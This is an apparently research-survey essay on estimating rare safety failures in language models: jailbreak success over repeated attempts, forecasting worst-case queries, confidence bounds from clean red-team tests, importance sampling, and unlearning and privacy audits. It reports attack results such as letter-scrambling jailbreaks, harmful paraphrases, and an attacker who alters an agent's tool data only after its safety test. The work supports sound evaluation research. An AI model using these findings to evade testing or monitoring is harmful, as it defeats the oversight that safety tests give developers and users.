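An item's chance of surviving every attempt falls exponentially as attempts increase. With a failure rate of 1%, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, 13% of surviving 200 and 0.004% of surviving 1,000. But the average across items with different failure rates does not fall exponentially, because the items with high rates fail early and the ones left have lower rates. Each further attempt therefore causes a smaller share of the remaining items to fail.

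After k attempts, nearly all items with rates well above 1/k have failed and nearly all items with rates well below 1/k have not, so H(k) is close to the share of items with rates below about 1/k. Suppose that near zero the share of items with a rate below x is proportional to x^b, with b > 0. Then H(k) roughly follows a power law, proportional to k^(−b). If b = 0.5, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many attempts to reduce the number of items that have not failed to a tenth of what it was.

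Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if the density of items near a rate of zero behaves like p^(b−1), then the negative logarithm of the any-of-k rate falls as k^(−b). This negative logarithm is almost equal to H(k) once H(k) is small. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies that the density has this form near zero.

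They checked the theory on data from an earlier jailbreak experiment that repeatedly tried 159 harmful prompts on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For individual prompts, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts on every model. The average over prompts followed a power law, except on Llama 3 8B, where the share of prompts broken rose faster than a power law allows. The attack broke every prompt on that model within the permitted attempts, so there were no nearly unbreakable prompts to slow the average down.

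Schaeffer and colleagues guess that such distributions turn up because people who build benchmarks want a range of difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in results that follow a power law. If they are right, the exponent depends on the choice of test items as well as on the model.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, put both kinds of growth into one formula. For large k,

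H(k) ≈ C × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

where μ depends on the safest items and ν on how many items are nearly as safe. If some items come arbitrarily close to never failing, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest item fails with some fixed probability, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum failure rate of 0.1%, for example, fewer than one item in 20,000 would survive 10,000 attempts. In their experiments, adding an adversarial string to the prompts made the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bend away from a power law, as it would if the string had left no prompt nearly safe.

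### A worked distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient model of how failure rates vary between items. It covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with mean α/(α + β). The parameter α corresponds to b above, so when α is small, many items have failure rates near zero.

A Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 49.5 has a mean failure rate of 1%, the same as models A and B in the earlier comparison, where A failed 1% of the time on every item and B always failed on one item in a hundred. Under this distribution, about half the items have failure rates below 0.5%, while roughly one in forty fails more than 5% of the time.

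Among items that have already held out j times, the mean failure rate on the next attempt is α/(α + β + j). That is 1% at the start, 0.33% after 100 refusals and 0.05% after 1,000. Multiplying the chances of surviving each attempt gives

H(k) = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

| Attempts per item | Model A: expected share that fails at least once | Beta distribution | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
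| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 93.0% | 1% |

At ten attempts, the Beta model is hard to tell from A. By 1,000 attempts, at least one attempt has succeeded on almost all of A's items, but more than a fifth of the Beta model's items have had no successful attempt.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

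In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this model into a forecasting method called SABER. A tester makes n attempts on each item and uses SABER to forecast how many items would fail within a much larger number of attempts, N.

The obvious way is to treat the observed failure rate of each item as its true rate and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This goes wrong on the items that matter most for large N. An item with no failures in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, and the forecast then assumes it will never fail. SABER instead finds the α and β that make the observed counts of failures most probable. The fitted curve allows for items whose rates are too low to have shown up yet. The forecast starts from the any-of-n rate that the tester actually observed:

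any-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/N)^α

In the worked example, 42.6% of items fail within 100 attempts, from which the formula predicts 81.8% for 1,000 attempts, but the exact value is 78.3%. The formula is an approximation for when the number of attempts is much larger than β, and 100 is only about twice the β of 49.5.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreak attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges, for 12 combinations in all. They used 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true any-of-1,000 rates, then tried to predict those rates from 100 attempts. SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

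SABER also estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466 where the true number was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

A fixed number of attempts is better spread across many items than used to repeat a few items many times. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 items. Safety datasets often have too few items for this, in which case testers can only repeat the ones they have.

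The forecasts tend to be too low. Nine of the 12 fell below the true rate, and the largest error was six points, with 82.5% predicted against 88.6%. A developer who uses SABER to decide whether a model is safe enough can therefore end up thinking the model is safer than it is. The Beta distribution also failed a test of fit in two of the 12 combinations and was borderline in a third, probably because too many requests almost never or almost always succeed.

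A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 extends the data tenfold, and these results give no direct support for forecasting from 100 to a million. Over very many attempts, the forecast depends on whether the remaining items have tiny failure rates or can't fail at all. A Beta distribution assumes that every item fails eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of items never fails, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. But after 100 attempts, an item with a failure rate of one in a million looks just like one that can't fail, so the data can hardly determine π.

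### When rankings reverse

The exponent also explains why an attack that succeeds less often on one try can succeed on more requests over many tries. Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, with an attack that randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalization. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeds more often on a single attempt. By the fifteenth attempt, random scrambling has succeeded on more of the requests, and after 1,000 attempts it has succeeded on 93% of them, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

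The fitted distributions explain this. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, which gives a mean success rate of about 27%. The attack almost always works on many requests and almost never works on many others, so repeating it adds little. For scrambling, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14. The mean is only about 15%, but fewer requests have a success rate near zero, and repeated attempts eventually succeed on most requests.

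In general, the attack with the larger α leaves fewer requests unbroken once k is large enough, regardless of the two means. Likewise, when two models face the same attack, the one with the larger α is less safe at large k. The k at which the curves cross also depends on β, and may be more attempts than a real attacker would make. The curves for two attacks with the same α may never cross.

### When attempts are not independent

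Whether attempts really are independent, with the same chance of success each time, depends on what the attacker repeats.

An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can pick a new request at random each time. Feng and colleagues work out this case, in which the chance of success in a given number of attempts depends only on the mean failure rate. If the mean is 1%, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success on model A, model B and the Beta model. The differences in the table above apply to an attacker who wants one particular answer and keeps asking for it.

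The assumption of a constant failure rate does not hold when the wording changes. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none intended to trick the target model. They estimated the failure rates by importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Paraphrasing often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated failure rate of about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. At those rates, a user would need three or four tries on average to get a failure with that paraphrase, compared with millions using the original wording.

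Suppose one of 25 wordings of a request gets past a safeguard 28% of the time and the other 24 never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and repeats it 100 times has about a 4% chance of success. Trying each wording four times also takes 100 attempts, but succeeds 73% of the time. A test that repeats one fixed wording can seriously underestimate what an attacker achieves with the same number of attempts, even if the attacker learns nothing from refusals.

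Attempts can also depend on each other because they share unrecorded conditions. The APST study mentions shared model state, temporary server effects and rate limits, and warns that error bars based on independence may be too narrow. Suppose an item fails 2% of the time in half of all sessions, perhaps because of how the provider configured the service that day, and never fails in the other half. Its average failure rate is 1%. The chance of seeing at least one failure in a hundred attempts is 43% if they all run in one session, and 63% if each runs in a separate session. A laboratory that collects all its samples in one session will see only one of the two conditions and report a failure rate of either about 2% or zero.

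## What can a test say about failures too rare to appear in it?

A developer sends 300 randomly chosen harmful requests to a model, and the model refuses all of them. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the mean failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of refusing all 300 requests.

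Statisticians turn this into an upper limit by looking for the failure rate U at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, U is 0.99%. For any large n, U is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no events does not show there is no risk.

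A model that never fails in 300 independent trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. The 95% means that the method sets this upper limit too low in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that this model fails less than 1% of the time, because that probability also depends on what the developer knew before the test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would complete tests of various sizes without failing. In the table, 520 prompts is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

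| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare ones. An AdvBench run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

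Kaur also asks how far a result should shift belief between a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. If p is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If p is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur adds that when failures are fairly common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In the 1% example, though, both results favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts.

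The same arithmetic applies to the worst item in a test. The 99% quantile is the failure rate that 99% of items do not exceed, so an item picked at random has a 99% chance of being at or below it. The chance that all n items in a test are at or below it is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer therefore needs 299 randomly chosen items to be 95% confident that the worst one has a failure rate above the 99% quantile. The 95% quantile needs 59 items and the 99.9% quantile needs 2,995. This calculation assumes that the developer can measure each item's failure rate exactly, and it does not show how bad the items beyond the quantile are.

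### Three hundred answers from thirty prompts

With 300 answers, a developer could test 300 prompts once each or 30 prompts ten times each. If no answer fails, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate in the first case. Whether that bound also holds in the second depends on how failures are spread across prompts.

Take the three models compared earlier, all with a mean failure rate of 1%. Model A fails 1% of the time on every item, model B always fails on one item in a hundred and never on the rest, and the Beta model lies in between. If the developer draws the prompts at random from a large collection, the chance of seeing no failures is:

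| | 300 prompts, one answer each | 30 prompts, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Beta model | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Model B | 4.9% | 74% |

With 30 prompts, model B passes three times out of four, because the test usually includes none of the prompts on which it fails. Running each prompt a thousand times would not change that. A developer who doesn't know how the failures are spread can safely count only the prompts, not the repeated runs. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

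Survey statisticians use a correction between these extremes. With m answers per prompt and a correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The correlation is 0 for model A, about 0.02 for the Beta model and 1 for model B, so 300 answers are equivalent to 300, 255 and 30 independent trials respectively. Kaur applies the correction to different prompts written from one template, which also tend to succeed or fail together. If a test consists of groups of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of only 0.1, its effective size is 29% of its nominal size. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation itself to get exact limits.

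Kaur's example of the confusion comes from the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. This supports a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated from the number of prompts reported.

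### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't distinguish a harmful request that the model would answer once in a thousand tries from one it would answer once in a billion, if it answers neither during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference by measuring each query's failure rate in a small test, then forecasting the highest rate among the much larger number of queries the model will receive in use.

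Measuring tiny rates by repeated sampling would take too long, so in most of the experiments the failure is one specific harmful sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so a single pass through the model gives the exact probability of that sentence.

The forecast begins by transforming each failure rate p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A rate of 0.1% becomes −1.93, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. The tester then sorts the scores and estimates S(ψ), the share of all queries that score above ψ. If the test has 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 of all queries should score above the highest test score, and about two in 1,000 should score above the second highest.

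The central assumption is that the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at the high end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows a distribution from one of three families, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel family. The theory does not establish that language models belong to this family. Jones and colleagues expect them to by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls along a similar curve as computing power grows. Their experiments are better evidence for this than the analogy.

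The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores. Among n queries in use, the worst one should be close to the score Q that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives

−ln n = aQ + b, so Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The published formula has ln n − b, which does not follow from the line before it and looks like a misprint for ln n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with the plus sign.

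Turning the score back into a failure rate gives

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test have failure rates above 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have rates above 1%. Then −ln p is 6.91 at one query in 100 and 4.61 at one in 1,000, a drop of one third. Repeating the drop gives the forecast:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Failure rate of the worst query |
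|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% (forecast) |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the harmful answer about 13% of the time, although no query in the test produced it much more than 1% of the time. With the sign as printed, the same line would give 99%.

### How far off the forecasts are

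Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, which had not yet been trained to behave as assistants.

The forecast of the worst query's failure rate was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the worse error for safety, 34% of the time. A comparison forecast came from fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which implies that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution, where p is a query's failure rate. That forecast was too low 72% of the time, because the many ordinary queries determined the curve's shape.

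The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Many of the rates were so small that even a huge relative error made little practical difference. Measured as differences in probability, the average errors were below two percentage points.

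In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer needs, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 queries. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term from the correct instructions. The forecast of the worst query's rate of harmful answers was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query in the test would also be the worst in use was off by a factor of about three.

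Ten points are very few for this extrapolation. Even if the tail is a straight line, the best estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of roughly a third of the slope. In the worked example, a slope a third higher or lower changes the forecast of 13% to about 21% or 7%. The uncertainty grows with every further factor of ten. Jones and colleagues never tested the method on more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had fitted it to.

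Schwarzer and Niekum separate this noise from errors that depend on the model. The ordinary way of estimating S makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. If the real tail curves upwards from the line, the forecast is too low, and it can be much too low if people use the model for a rare kind of request that never appeared in the test. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million breaks the model. A test of a million prompts probably contains none, while ten billion prompts in use contain about a hundred. A better way of fitting the line would not help, because the ordinary prompts carry no information about how the model handles the rare kind.

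They tried the forecast on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 open models they tested. In one split, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts, and the forecast for another 2,050, about eight times as many, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

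To fix this, they train the model until the forecast works. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and penalise the model for any gap between the forecast and the actual worst cases. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a milder version reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

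Without a safeguard, the same training can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one run of the password game, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block training signals that would raise a prompt's risk, or penalise rises above the original level. A developer using their method would have to report the level of risk as well as the forecast's accuracy.

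### Sampling from a model that fails more often

All of this requires failure rates for individual queries. Calculating the probability of one sentence takes little compute, but a harmful answer may be worded in countless ways, and sampling until one appears requires a lot of it. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, which they used to get their results on paraphrases.

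If x_1 to x_k are answers sampled from an altered version of the model that refuses less often, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × [h(x_1) p(x_1)/q(x_1) + … + h(x_k) p(x_k)/q(x_k)]

Here h is 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models, respectively, give answer x. An answer that the altered model gives a thousand times as often as the original does counts for a thousandth as much. On average, this weighting exactly offsets the change in how often each answer appears, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

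For example, suppose the original model has only one harmful answer to a request and gives it once in 10,000 tries, while the altered model gives it once in five. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 100 times, each time with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's true rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would see no failures 95% of the time.

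In this example, importance sampling reaches the same precision with about 2,500 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer, and they estimate rates around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction is smaller in practice because harmful answers vary in wording and have very different weights, so a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the total. Making the altered model more willing to answer produces more harmful samples but also moves it further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues search for the setting that gives the least variable estimates and mix in some of the original model's behaviour.

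*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose half of the original model's failures on a request are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 100,000 tries. If the true failure rate is again one in 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 99.5% chance of containing no failures of this kind, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of cases, one such failure, with a weight of 5, will raise the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. The estimate is right on average, but a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

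Very low estimates are also difficult to check. Angell and colleagues compared theirs with direct counts from 10,000 answers, which would include about one failure if the rate were one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by direct sampling. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, the estimate also cannot fall much below that rate, however safe the model is. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester with only a chat window cannot use it.

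Angell and colleagues then used the rates to forecast risk on new queries. If F(t) is the share of queries with a failure rate of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

They estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and predicted the risk in the remaining 70% well. The random split made this test easier, because it put versions of nearly every original request on both sides. The formula also extrapolates less than the Gumbel line. For any t above the highest rate in the test, the estimated F(t) is 1, so the forecast is that no query's rate will ever exceed t.

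### Getting by with fewer answers

Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the required computation further. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. Measuring a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 can take about a million ordinary samples, and nearly all of that computation goes into completing refusals. The method stops partway through the answers and uses the remaining computation on the unusual ones.

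Suppose the tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, 98 look like refusals and two look as if the model might comply. The tester then continues 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98. The two had a total weight of 0.02, so each of their 50 copies gets 0.0004, while each copy from the other 98 gets 0.0196. After several rounds of this, the tester adds up the weights of the harmful answers.

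Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the partial answers, though a bad sorting rule makes it less precise. They sort by the model's internal activity, which can indicate early whether an answer will be unsafe. The samples all come from the original model, so the tester can reuse them if the definition of failure changes.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses the model's internal activity, but samples directly from it. It does this because classical rare-event methods are hard to apply to text, which has no values between one word and another.

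Another shortcut is to extrapolate between models. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version of it that rarely refuses. They measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request and extrapolate to the original model. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the blend gets closer to the original. If a blend halfway to the original complies 10% of the time and one three quarters of the way complies 1% of the time, the original should comply about 0.1% of the time.

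They tested this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method predicted which of these the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries as well as direct sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also did better than importance sampling. But the score they used, AUROC, measures only whether the method ranks the requests the model eventually answers above the others. A method could rank them perfectly and still underestimate every failure rate by a factor of ten. Extrapolation also lacks the guarantee that importance sampling has, because the line may not stay straight all the way to the original model.

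### Fitting the shape of the tail

Extreme value theory offers another number, the tail index, usually written ξ. It describes how quickly ever more extreme values become rare. To estimate it, a tester picks a high threshold, keeps only the scores above it, and fits a curve for the share of these that exceed the threshold by more than y:

share = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale. If ξ is zero, the share falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, meaning extreme scores are more common than an exponential curve would predict. If ξ is negative, scores cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Two models with the same mean and CVaR could in principle have different values of ξ, and the one with the higher ξ would be more dangerous over billions of queries.

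Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, looked for such a pair among four open models. Each model completed 30,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier scored the completions for toxicity. The criteria Zhou set in advance ruled out three results that would otherwise have looked like discoveries.

One concerned sample size. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference about thirty times smaller. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold. With N such scores, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N. Zhou calculates from this that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold per model, even when ξ is near zero. If the threshold is the 95% quantile, that means over 30,000 prompts. The pilot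 data had passed a standard test of fit, but that test checks whether the curve has the right form, not whether the estimate is precise.

The classifier caused a second error because its scores cannot exceed 1 and very toxic texts cluster just below that limit. On the original scale, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. When Zhou raised the threshold and stretched the scale so that it had no upper limit, ξ fell to between 0 and −0.18. Failure rates also lie between 0 and 1, so a tail index computed directly from them could be wrong for the same reason. Jones and colleagues' transformation removes the upper limit.

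The remaining false discovery came from trying several thresholds. At the 97% quantile, two of the models differed by 0.139, enough to meet the criteria, but the estimates changed considerably at neighbouring thresholds. Anyone who had looked only at the 97% quantile would have reported the difference as real.

Zhou found no pair with similar means and CVaRs but clearly different values of ξ. Only one pair was similar enough to compare, and its ξ values differed by 0.095, just below the minimum of 0.10 that Zhou had set. The test had a less than even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10, so the result is weak evidence that tail shapes are alike and stronger evidence that most safety tests are too small to measure them.

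### When use differs from the test

Every limit and forecast above, like the guarantees of Snell and colleagues, assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries the model receives in use. Kaur points out that without some such connection, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. For example, a model might fail only on requests in one dialect, which could be absent from the test but make up most of the requests in use.

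Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. A gap is to be expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attackers' requests, of which no large public collection exists.

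We can still limit the failure rate in use under a weaker assumption. If no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test. With 300 trials without a failure and w = 5, the upper limit rises from 1% to 5%. A developer can sometimes justify a value of w for ordinary users by examining past traffic. Justifying one for attackers is much harder, because they look for a kind of request that works and then send many requests of that kind.

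Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal soon makes requests that fall outside the distribution used to fit the forecast.

Testers can adapt too, but Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each is based on the last reply, because the messages are not independent. How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model is safe depends on how often such campaigns break unsafe and safe models. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns multiply those odds by less than eight. These numbers are illustrative, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never publish how often their red teams break a model known to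 be unsafe.

An attacker may also wait until the test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers someone who can interfere with an AI agent, for example by altering the data its tools return, and who does nothing until the agent passes its safety test. During the test, the agent behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so no analysis of the results can reveal the threat. If the agent then works through H tasks without supervision, the expected number of extra failures is at least

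H × (v − p) × c

where v is the failure rate under attack, p is the rate without one, and c is the chance that an agent free of interference passes the test. With 1,000 tasks, v at 50%, p at 1% and c at 95%, that is about 466 extra failures.

This formula does not include the size of the test. A stricter test can rule out a smaller rise in the failure rate during testing, though it needs four times as many trials each time that rise is halved. In one of Singh's settings, ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 22,942 trials, and only 40 were available. But if agents without an attacker pass the stricter test as often as before, an attacker that waits until testing is over does just as much damage.

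Continued monitoring after the test helps. In simulated banking tasks, an attacker who waited until the test was over caused about two additional security violations in every four tasks. When Singh added a monitor that could permanently withdraw the agent's permission to operate, violations by an attacker who knew the monitor's rule fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, although the agent also carried out fewer of the tasks.

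## Does unlearning leave some items behind when the average looks clean?

After unlearning, a model may still answer 5% of the questions about the forget set correctly. The method may have left one fact in twenty intact. But the model may also have forgotten everything, because a model can correctly answer questions about facts it never saw.

### What a forgotten item should look like

A model that has never read about a person named Giovanni Rossi may still guess that he is Italian. An unlearned model should therefore be compared with a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten (the forget set), called the retrained model. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted a random tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained an image classifier on the rest. It correctly classified 94.7% of the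 deleted images and 94.4% of new test images. Perfect forgetting in this case means about 95% accuracy on the deleted images, and a method that reduced it to 0% would have damaged the model in some other way.

Matching the retrained model's average is not enough either. Suppose a developer tests 100 facts and the retrained model gets 20 of them right by guessing. The unlearned model also gets 20 right. If they are the same 20, unlearning has worked. If they are 20 others, the model still holds 20 facts that nobody could guess, and it has lost the ability to make 20 ordinary guesses. The averages match in both cases, so the useful figure is the difference on each item:

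excess_i = p_i − r_i

Here p_i is the rate at which the unlearned model gives the answer to item i, and r_i is the retrained model's rate. In the second case, the excess is +100 points on 20 facts and −100 points on 20 others, which averages to zero.

Retraining a large language model for every test takes too much compute, so researchers often use small models or train models on invented facts that the models could not have learned elsewhere. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of questions about 200 fictitious authors.

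According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), real forget sets often don't match what the model has memorised, and this mismatch makes unlearning unstable and harms the model's general performance. It can also make unlearning look more complete than it is. If a model knew only 60 of 100 facts and unlearning removes 30 of those 60, accuracy is 30%. That looks as if 70% of the facts were removed, although the model has kept half of what it knew.

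### The most exposed training example

The clearest case against averages comes from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model guesses whether a particular example was in its training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals that they were a patient there.

A strong version of the attack, called LiRA, begins by training many models with the example and many without it. The attacker records how confident each model is in the example's correct label and fits a bell curve to each group. For the model under attack, the attacker then calculates

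ratio = (likelihood of its score under the "with" curve) / (likelihood under the "without" curve)

and guesses that the example was in the training data if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Researchers report the true positive rate, the share of training examples that the attacker identifies, at a fixed false positive rate, the share of other examples that the attacker wrongly accuses.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show how little this average says about any one person. They invented a deliberately useless defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one fixed example is in the training data and 0 if not, so it exposes that example completely and protects all the others completely. Over a dataset D of members and non-members, any attack on it satisfies

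true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|

If one of 50,000 examples is exposed, the attacker's average advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points. Adding more safe examples improves this score further but does not protect the exposed example.

Ordinary training also exposes some examples far more than others. Aerni and colleagues attacked models that had each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of the training images. They then used 20,000 such models to measure each image separately. The attack detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it, with false alarms in 0.1% of the models trained without it. The first test used one threshold for all images and the second used a separate threshold for each, so the two figures are not exactly the mean and maximum of one distribution.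 But luck cannot explain the 99.9% figure, because about 10,000 models had trained on each image.

Even an average over the worst 1% of images hides how exposed the worst one is. When Aerni and colleagues tested the 500 most exposed images together, the attack identified 63% of them. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as images of people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, or a boat on land. A model can learn little about these from the other images, so it has to memorise them.

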